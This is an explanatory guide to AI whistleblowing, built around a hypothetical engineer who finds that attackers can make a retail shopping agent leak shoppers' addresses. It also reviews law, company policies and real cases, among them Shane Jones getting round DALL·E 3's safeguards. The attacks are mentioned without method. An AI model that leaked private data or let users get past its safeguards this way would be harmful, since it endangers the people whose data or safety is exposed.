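Employees most need a formal channel when an ordinary conversation has failed, so it must work even if the manager is the problem. A report has to reach someone who can overrule the manager, which doesn't happen if the compliance office simply forwards it to the manager for comment. Reports of serious danger should also reach the board, because senior executives may have approved the launch themselves.

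The channel should accept anonymous reports and let the investigator ask the sender questions, for example through a numbered mailbox. But anonymity would do little to protect Ruth. Her manager already has her memo, so a complaint about four leaks in thirty attempts would identify her. A signed report may protect her better, because if the company later dismisses her, she will have to show that it knew she had complained.

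The deadline for answering a report also matters. EU law gives companies seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months to say what they are doing about it. Those limits may suit an inquiry into false accounts, but Ruth's agent launches next week. A channel for AI products needs a faster route for faults in a pending release, and Ruth should put the launch date in the first sentence of her report.

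The company should forbid retaliation through poor reviews or dull assignments as well as through dismissal. It should also publish the results of reports. For instance, it could announce that employees filed 40 reports last year, investigators confirmed 15, three changed a release, and two of the people who reported had since left. Staff could then judge the channel by its record without anyone having to reveal what a report said.

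The best evidence that such channels help companies comes from outside AI. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 American public companies made through one hotline provider. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines. In a 2018 summary, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one with more reports than five in six others.

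This result counts against the common assumption that many reports are a sign of a bad company. If Ruth's compliance office boasts that it had no reports last year, the reason may be that employees don't trust it. But the result doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a company whose managers listen may get more reports and also treat its customers better.

### What five AI companies have published

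An employee can't easily compare reporting channels at frontier companies, because most keep their policies private. The table combines what the companies have published with scores from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The scores measure whether a company has made clear that its secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety disclosures. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists them as of January 2026.

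| Company | Published policy on raising concerns | Score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 7 |
| Anthropic | Narrower policy on breaches of its own safety framework | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | None | 7 (for Google) |
| Meta | None | 0 |
| xAI | None | 0 |

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. OpenAI says the policy prohibits retaliation and that a 24-hour Integrity Line takes anonymous reports from staff who don't want to go through their manager. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. The policy also confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and California's attorney general.

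AIWI found several weaknesses in the policy. The promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, so an employee might be unable to enforce it in court. The policy doesn't clearly separate investigators from executives or from the legal and personnel departments. It also doesn't rule out using attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers confidential, to withhold an investigation from a court. If lawyers ran an inquiry into Ruth's leak and confirmed it, she might never be able to use their findings.

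Anthropic's policy covers non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk. This scope helps someone who thinks the company has skipped a promised safeguard, but leaves out many ordinary product faults. However, Anthropic was the only company to get full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

The three companies without a published policy may have good internal ones, but recruits can't read them before accepting a job and outsiders can't point out flaws. AIWI therefore runs a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which asks AI companies first to publish their policies and then to report how well their whistleblowing systems work. Its supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. For the campaign, AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and gave the findings to the company's leaders.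 OpenAI replied that it had already begun a revision, so the 2026 version wasn't solely a result of the campaign.

### Talking to outside evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI opened another possible route for concerns. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI promised them discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Staff may therefore speak to these evaluators, at least about the work under assessment.

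The evaluators are more limited in how they can use the information. Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test. If Apollo finds the gap in the test logs, it can publish the finding. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

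A concern may also reach the board this way. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its complete, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce will have only six weeks, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its published terms cover access, payment, the choice of staff, disputes and publication, but not protection for an employee who approaches the evaluators on her own initiative.

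That omission matters because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers earlier that autumn. Tomek Korbak had been a point of contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Jasmine Wang said an IT error had let her see an executive's email, which she opened by accident, and that she reported this within minutes.

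OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates, sided with the researchers and argued that companies that police themselves will share only what they want to.

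Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company needs rules about what its staff share with evaluators, who have no automatic right to see customers' data or details of an unpatched security flaw. But if the researchers' account is right, even people whose job is to brief evaluators can't be sure where the limits are. An employee in that position should ask for written permission that names the evaluator, the subject and the kinds of documents she may share.

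*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommended giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, documents and staff, and a clear way to escalate concerns. It also recommended that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

### What secrecy contracts can and cannot forbid

Ruth's non-disclosure agreement can lawfully stop her from giving the agent's source code to a competitor or showing a friend the plans for next year's product. It can generally also stop her from giving confidential test results to a journalist. Courts enforce such agreements because companies have legitimate secrets, and customers also benefit when staff keep their data private.

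The agreement can't forbid every disclosure. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding someone from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. Ruth can therefore describe the leak to her own lawyer, but she should show the lawyer only what is needed to answer her question, and she still has no reason to copy a database of shoppers' addresses.

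An invalid clause can still silence people. Ruth may not know it is invalid, and testing it in court could cost more than she has. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton advises companies to check their severance agreements, codes of conduct and even training materials for wording that breaches the SEC rule, but its *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that the SEC has been giving less priority to enforcing that rule.

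Non-disparagement agreements usually come up when an employee is leaving and the company offers her money to sign. She can reasonably weigh extra severance pay against her freedom to speak. The terms are much harsher if the company threatens to withhold shares she has already earned.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

For years, starting in 2017, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the company's exit agreement commonly faced losing their vested equity, according to AIWI. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, so outsiders did not know about it.

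Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He refused to sign its exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he didn't yet know what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

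On 17 May, the news site Vox published an investigation into the exit agreements, which more than 500 people may have signed. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause allowing this, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI then removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

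OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. But the threat could still work, because employees deciding whether to sign had no way of knowing that. Other companies also had gagging terms. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had begun removing them from its severance agreements in June and wouldn't enforce the old ones.

Publicity did all this within days, before any court had ruled. The case is encouraging but a poor precedent, because Kokotajlo could bear the loss of most of his family's wealth, he worked at a famous company, and reporters were interested. The law that allowed OpenAI to offer such contracts stayed the same, as the legal publication Lawfare pointed out in a comment quoted by AIWI. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements broke federal rules, but no SEC action has become public.

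If Ruth resigns, she should ask for time to read the exit agreement before signing it. She should also ask in writing whether she must sign it to keep her vested shares.

### Which laws would protect Ruth's report

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law, so they suit reports of embezzlement better than reports of bad engineering. The address leak may well break a law, since companies have legal duties to protect personal data, and the sales team may be deceiving retailers. But suppose Ruth finds a second fault: when shoppers ask about cleaning products, the agent occasionally recommends mixing two that give off a poisonous gas, which could kill someone. These laws may not protect her if she reports it, because selling the agent would not necessarily be illegal, even if its maker later had to pay damages.

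California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a law or regulation. She can report it to an agency, her boss, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Ruth's report of the leak would probably qualify, especially if she mentions data protection and the false assurances to retailers, but her report about the cleaning products might not. New York's law also covers activities that an employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

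#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier AI developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

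A protected employee can report a "specific and substantial" danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
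- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to 60 people on 60 different days and all of them died, the harm still wouldn't meet this definition.

The Act also protects covered staff who report that their company has broken it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who can show that her employer skipped a test promised in its framework doesn't have to prove that anyone might die. This protection is weaker when the framework is vague, because a commitment to "consider" something is hard to breach.

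These large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. This comes close to the formal channel described earlier, although the Act doesn't require companies to publish the results.

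None of this helps Ruth, because her company builds its agent on someone else's model, she has no responsibility for catastrophic risk, and the harm at issue, a stalker getting one address, would not injure 50 people.

#### The EU directive

Ruth would be better off if she worked in the European Union. The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches in listed areas of EU law, including product safety, consumer protection and personal data. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but an employee may go straight to the authorities. She would need reasonable grounds to believe her report is true. The leak would probably count as a failure to keep personal data secure, regardless of what the AI Act requires.

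Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself, with effect from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, but not the whistleblowing provision. Such a delay would still affect employees, since a company can't breach a duty that doesn't yet bind it. Ruth gains little from Article 87 because the Act places few duties on a shop's customer-service agent. An engineer at a frontier company gains more, because makers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks.

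#### Securities and product-safety rules

US securities law is about what companies tell investors, so a dangerous product alone isn't grounds for a report to the SEC. If Ruth's company raised money by claiming that its agent could reveal only a shopper's own orders, she might be able to report a possible fraud. Someone whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, so a $5 million penalty could bring an award of $500,000 to $1.5 million.

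She shouldn't count on an award. Debevoise noted that the SEC paid whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years, and that its current leadership had brought just one AI-related fraud case. Her legal protection also depends on where she reports. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects people who report internally, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities.

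Product-safety laws protect staff in particular industries. One federal statute covers employees of companies that make or sell consumer products, and another covers employees of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers who report vehicle defects. The second could protect an engineer at a carmaker who reported a dangerous flaw in driving software. Ruth would struggle to claim protection under either statute because her agent is software that retailers rent.

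#### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. It would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if no law had been broken. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal law has used this test for decades, though only for government employees, and that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe.

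They illustrate the need with the Hugging Face attack. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the danger and told a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The bill would cover both internal and external reports and stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. According to AIWI, it would also make restrictive secrecy agreements unenforceable and give wronged employees double back pay. Someone who lost $200,000 in wages could recover $400,000 plus legal fees.

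As of August 2026 the bill had not become law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covered contractors. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections.

| Law | Address leak | Dangerous advice on cleaning products |
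| --- | --- | --- |
| California's general law | Probably protected | Doubtful unless Ruth can point to a law |
| SB 53 | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York's general law | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| EU directive | Probably protected | Uncertain |
| SEC rules | Only if the company may have misled investors | Only if the company may have misled investors |
| US product-safety laws | Probably not protected | Doubtful |
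| Proposed federal AI law | Would probably be protected | Would probably be protected |

A fault that only makes the agent bad at its job would qualify under almost none of the table's rows. If the agent misunderstands one question in five and wastes shoppers' time, Ruth can complain to her manager, but the company might not break any whistleblower law by firing her for complaining. So when she reports a fault, she should say what is illegal or dangerous about it, if anything is, and not just call the product unready.

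### How an employee proves retaliation

Suppose the company dismisses Ruth ten days after she reports the leak and tells her she has missed too many deadlines. She would generally have to show that the law protected her report, that the people who dismissed her knew about it, and that it contributed to their decision.

Companies rarely write down that they are punishing someone, so employees rely on indirect evidence. Ruth could produce good performance reviews from the spring, or show that two colleagues missed the same deadlines and kept their jobs. The company could answer with an email from a month before her report showing that her manager was already planning to dismiss her. That would be strong evidence that the report didn't cause her dismissal.

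The burden of proof can decide a close case. Under California's general law and SB 53, an employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. For many kinds of protected complaint, California also presumes retaliation if the employer punishes the employee within 90 days, although the employer can rebut this. Under the EU directive, a worker need only show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it had other grounds.

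#### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults. Sayidali and colleagues report that this happened within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising child safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denied this.

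The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits a genuine complaint that happened to arrive in the same weeks. A court would want to know who made the discrimination complaint and when, whether the investigators knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing. The public has no reliable answers to these questions. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, conclude that almost no one could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

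Even if she could prove the link, the law might protect only some of what she said. Erotic content for adults is generally legal, so an argument that the launch was unwise might not count as whistleblowing. A warning that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were failing would be much more likely to qualify, because federal law deals directly with child exploitation.

#### Figure AI's head of product safety

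Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, until the company fired him in September 2025. He sued that November, alleging that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company fired him days after his most direct and best-documented warnings.

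Figure AI replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance. It called his allegations falsehoods and said it would discredit them in court. According to his complaint, however, the company told him at the time that it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction. Courts often treat a change of explanation as a sign that the stated reason isn't the real one. But both reasons could be true, and the complaint gives only his side.

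Gruendel's case also shows how a safety concern can become a legal one. He claims that Figure AI showed prospective investors a safety plan and then gutted it after they invested. If he can support that, he doesn't have to rely only on arguing that the robots were dangerous, because misleading investors can be fraud.

The disputes over both dismissals depend on records that the employers mostly hold. An employee who expects trouble should keep a dated list of whom she told, when she told them, and how they replied, without copying confidential material into it. If she is dismissed, she should see a lawyer quickly, because a complaint under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must usually reach the US Department of Labor within 180 days, and one under the main federal workplace safety law within 30 days.

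## Going to regulators, the press or the public

The launch is three days away, and the compliance office has acknowledged Ruth's report but hasn't said whether it will delay the release. She could now report the leak to someone outside the company. She might lose her job and damage her employer by doing so, so she needs a good reason and a recipient who can do something about the leak.

### When she may go outside, and when she must

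The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test for when engineers may go public about an unsafe product, and when they must. He proposed it in his writing on the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. The passage quoted in *DeGeorge's Conditions* gives three conditions that make going public permissible and two more that make it a duty. TU Delft's *Dealing with Ethical Dilemmas in Professional Engineering* restates the last two for students.

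| Condition | Needed for | Ruth's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product will do serious and considerable harm | Permission | A stalker could find someone's home, though most leaks would do less harm |
| She has told her superiors | Permission | Her manager read the memo and refused |
| She has exhausted the internal channels, including the board | Permission | She hasn't written to the board |
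| Her evidence would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | Duty | She has transcripts of thirty attempts |
| She has good reason to think disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost | Duty | This depends on whom she tells |

When a launch is close, a company could use the condition about internal channels to keep a critic busy until the product is out. A better condition is that each channel has had a fair chance to act before the harm occurs. Ruth can email the board today, give the launch date and ask for an answer within 48 hours. If nobody replies by then, she has met that condition.

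The last condition means that Ruth can't settle the moral question before choosing whom to tell. A government agency is unlikely to stop a launch in three days, but a retailer could refuse to connect its records this afternoon. She might therefore have a duty to warn retailers, if she can do so lawfully, but be only permitted, not obliged, to talk to a newspaper.

### Davis's objections and the complicity theory

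Another philosopher, Michael Davis, argued that conditions like these don't fit real whistleblowers. Under such conditions, disclosure is a duty to prevent harm to others when the personal sacrifice is reasonable, yet many whistleblowers lose their careers. Some famous disclosures also came too late to prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, a Morton Thiokol engineer who had opposed Challenger's launch, testified about the launch after the crew had died. And whistleblowers fail so often that few can have good reason to expect success.

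In Davis's alternative, as CIO Wiki summarises it, the point of whistleblowing is more to avoid complicity in wrongdoing than to prevent it. Roughly, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes, correctly and with good grounds, that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks.

Ruth helped build the agent, and the sales team is telling retailers that it keeps records safe. On Davis's theory, she should correct that claim even if no one can stop the launch. But on the same theory, a payroll clerk who came across the transcripts by chance would have no such duty, although he could protect just as many shoppers. That seems wrong, because the shoppers are in the same danger either way.

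Defenders of De George's approach reply that Davis misread both the conditions and the cases. His point about failure, for instance, counts only against the duty to speak, because someone who expects to fail can still meet the three conditions for permission. Davis's theory explains why Ruth might feel more bound to speak than the clerk, but it helps her less in choosing whom to tell, since even a disclosure that protects nobody might end her complicity.

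### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | What it can do | Evidence it needs | What the employee risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Demand documents and, within its powers, seek penalties or a recall | Facts that suggest a breach or defect, and where to find the records | Retaliation, or months without an answer |
| Legislator | Question the company in public, hold hearings, change the law | A clear account of a problem that affects many people | Retaliation, with legal protection that varies |
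| Journalist | Publish within days or weeks | Documents, or several sources who confirm one another | A leak investigation, dismissal or a lawsuit |
| The public, through an open letter | Put pressure on the company and draw in other staff | Little for a general demand, much more for an accusation | Retaliation against named signatories |

A regulator is most useful when it has power over the product. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, can press a carmaker to recall a faulty car, but a shop doesn't need approval from any American agency to release a chatbot. Ruth's best choice is probably the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or her state's attorney general, because both enforce consumer-protection law.

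The FTC can act against misleading claims, such as the sales team's assurance to retailers. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Shoppers who have never used an agent, for example, can hardly avoid a leak from it.

In 2026, the FTC used this power to investigate frontier AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, in an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.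 Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An inquiry doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and the FTC can decline to pursue a tip.

When a regulator can demand documents from a company, an employee doesn't have to take any. Ruth can tell the agency that the company has transcripts dated two weeks before launch, and say who received them and which system holds them. A journalist can't compel the company to hand anything over, so an employee who goes to the press will feel more pressure to copy files, which increases her legal risk.

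Anonymity also gives limited protection. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* includes a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles to find out which employees had seen the leaked information. Ruth's manager could identify her without such a tool because he or she already has her memo.

She should also keep the wording that worked out of anything public, since attackers would copy it. A reporter can describe the danger without explaining the trick. She can give the exact wording to an agency or, if her lawyer agrees, to a retailer's security team.

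### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In early December 2023, Shane Jones, a senior engineer at Microsoft, found a way around some of the safeguards on DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model that powered Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. In Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, he wrote that he had reported the flaw to Microsoft and then, as the company told him to, to OpenAI.

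On 14 December Jones posted a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. He told Microsoft about the post, and his manager soon replied that the legal department wanted it deleted immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it but says he never received the explanation.

He kept raising his concerns inside the company for nearly three months. He wrote to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, met the senior managers in charge of Designer and published an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. The office received reports at an email address shared by five employees and issued no tracking numbers. One of Designer's leaders told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the Designer team.

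Jones also wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general in January 2024, and later met Senate staff. On 6 March he wrote to the board committee and the FTC. He sent the committee more than 200 troubling images made with Designer. The prompt "car accident" had produced a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car, and another prompt teenagers with assault rifles. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw Designer until it was safer. When the company refused, he suggested adding warnings and raising the Android app's age rating to 17.

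The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter but declined to say more, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). Microsoft told O'Brien that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels".

Two days later, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, including the one about teenagers with rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Designer could still produce images of violent car crashes. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts*, the company described the changes as part of its continuous monitoring.

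Jones's disclosure probably caused those blocks. His internal complaints about the rifle images had not led to a fix, but one came within two days of the news coverage. The press deserves more credit than the FTC, which had announced no action. However, Microsoft mostly blocked particular prompts, a much smaller change than Jones had wanted, and, as AIWI notes, never took the product off the market.

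Jones kept his job. He didn't fully meet De George's condition about internal channels, because he wrote to the board and the FTC on the same day, leaving the board no time to respond. But his three months of reports had already given Microsoft a fair chance to act.

### Lukasz Krupski and Tesla

Lukasz Krupski prepared cars for delivery at Tesla in Norway. In March 2019 he burned himself pulling a flaming part out of a car, and Elon Musk emailed to thank him and invited further feedback. According to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*, he told Musk that the service area contained flammable items and lacked fire extinguishers. Within weeks he noticed monitoring software on his work laptop. His manager said the emails had caused problems with Musk. Tesla moved Krupski to a less visible position and formally disciplined him.

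In late 2021 Krupski discovered that he could open company data far beyond what his job required. It included years of complaints about cars that accelerated or braked unexpectedly while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He expected more retaliation if he reported this internally, so in November he went to NHTSA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Tesla fired him the following month.

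He then gave the German business newspaper Handelsblatt more than 100 gigabytes of data, according to Carscoops. The files covered about 2,400 complaints of unexpected acceleration and 1,500 of unexpected braking. Handelsblatt began publishing its findings in May 2023.

Some of the data could have harmed other people. *Man vs. Musk* (2023), a New York Times article carried in the Oman Observer, reported that the data contained employees' Social Security numbers and that the Dutch privacy regulator was investigating the breach. Tesla told staff it had no evidence that anyone had misused their information. Krupski had also shared the data with Aaron Greenspan, a Tesla critic who had bet that the company's share price would fall. Greenspan urged him to contact NHTSA, and said he began closing out those bets soon after hearing from Krupski. A company can easily use such a connection to question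 an employee's motives.

Police searched Krupski's home in June 2023 and seized almost all his electronic devices, and Tesla obtained an injunction that stopped him from sharing its data. A Norwegian court lifted the injunction in July 2024. That December, Krupski won a retaliation case against Tesla. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla* reported that the court awarded him 150,000 kroner, about £10,000, plus nearly 2 million kroner for legal costs. He had sought €250,000. He told the Times that he had suffered from depression, anxiety and sleeplessness, and AIWI reports that he remains unemployed.

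AIWI also credits his reports with contributing to Tesla's recall of two million cars. The dates make his contribution look smaller:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 2021 | NHTSA opens an investigation into Autopilot |
| November 2021 | Krupski reports to NHTSA |
| February 2022 | NHTSA opens a separate inquiry into unexpected braking |
| May 2023 | Handelsblatt begins publishing |
| December 2023 | Tesla recalls about two million cars |
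| June 2026 | NHTSA closes the braking inquiry without requiring action |

The first investigation began because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at crash scenes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Investigators eventually analysed 956 reported crashes. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they concluded that Tesla hadn't done enough to keep drivers attentive. The recall addressed that weakness, which is different from sudden acceleration or braking.

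The braking inquiry was closer to Krupski's complaint and began three months after it. But NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) attributes the inquiry to a rise in complaints from owners. Investigators found no collisions among the 2021 and 2022 models they examined, although they said closing the case didn't mean there was no defect.

Krupski said NHTSA had interviewed him several times, so he may have helped investigators interpret Tesla's data. But they were studying crashes before he contacted them, and the recall would probably have happened without him. His disclosures more clearly informed the public, because Handelsblatt's reporting showed how many complaints Tesla had received.

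### Why 22 cases don't give a success rate

AIWI has published six cases with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. Its *Case Studies* reports that "100% of cases resulted in company impact" for the named group. But as with internal reports, an employee can't estimate her chance of success from six known cases.

AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70 that it had found. Suppose 100 employees contact regulators or journalists, and 94 hear nothing back while six make the news. A researcher who works from news reports will find only the six and may conclude that disclosure always has an effect.

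AIWI also counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, so a widely reported case can qualify even if the product stays the same. Even if the six cases were a random sample, success in all of them would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 61%, since 0.61⁶ is about 5%. AIWI didn't ask the companies to confirm its accounts, and it acknowledges that it's still uncertain how effective the changes are.

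A disclosure about Meta shows how going to the press can work. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Because the anonymous source had exposed a specific written rule, outsiders could check whether Meta changed it.

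### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employee whistleblowers who were named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

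The 82% figure isn't Ruth's chance of losing her job, because it comes from employees' own allegations about serious frauds that became public, and most of the period it covers came before the stronger federal protections of 2002. It also leaves out people who stayed anonymous, perhaps successfully. But it is a reason to save money and find a lawyer before going outside the company, in case of retaliation.

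Money seemed to affect who came forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Safety disclosures rarely bring such a reward, so an AI employee may face similar losses with much less to make up for them.

### Petitions, refusals and strikes

Employees can also go public together. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) classified 150 collective actions over ethical issues, drawn mainly from news reports. Letters and petitions made up 73 of them, and protest strikes only 11.

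In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a $9 million Pentagon contract to develop computer vision for drones. They wanted Google to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. Nine influential engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for sensitive government work. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI weapons. The employees won most of what they asked for, though Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

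The nine Google engineers' refusal to build the feature probably strengthened the petition because it threatened future contracts. Other engineers could have built it, but Google didn't want to alienate the nine. Hundreds of employees at GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting company, unsuccessfully asked it to end a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but these were a tiny fraction of GitHub's tens of millions of users, so the company could ignore them.

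It is often hard to tell what a letter achieved. In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. Amazon suspended police use two years later, after academic studies, civil-rights campaigns and mass protests over the murder of George Floyd. Employees helped keep attention on the issue, but they were one influence among several.

Boag and colleagues found that some early campaigns had succeeded with only 1–3% of the workforce, partly because companies feared losing recruits. Companies then learned that they could wait out a few days of bad press if staff did nothing more. A letter therefore works better when signatories have agreed on what they will do if managers refuse. The researchers had an incomplete archive and couldn't see the organisers' plans, so their counts are better evidence of which tactics reached the news than of which ones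 work.

### Two letters from AI company staff

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclosed risks publicly after other channels had failed. This last condition resembles De George's requirement that employees first exhaust internal channels.

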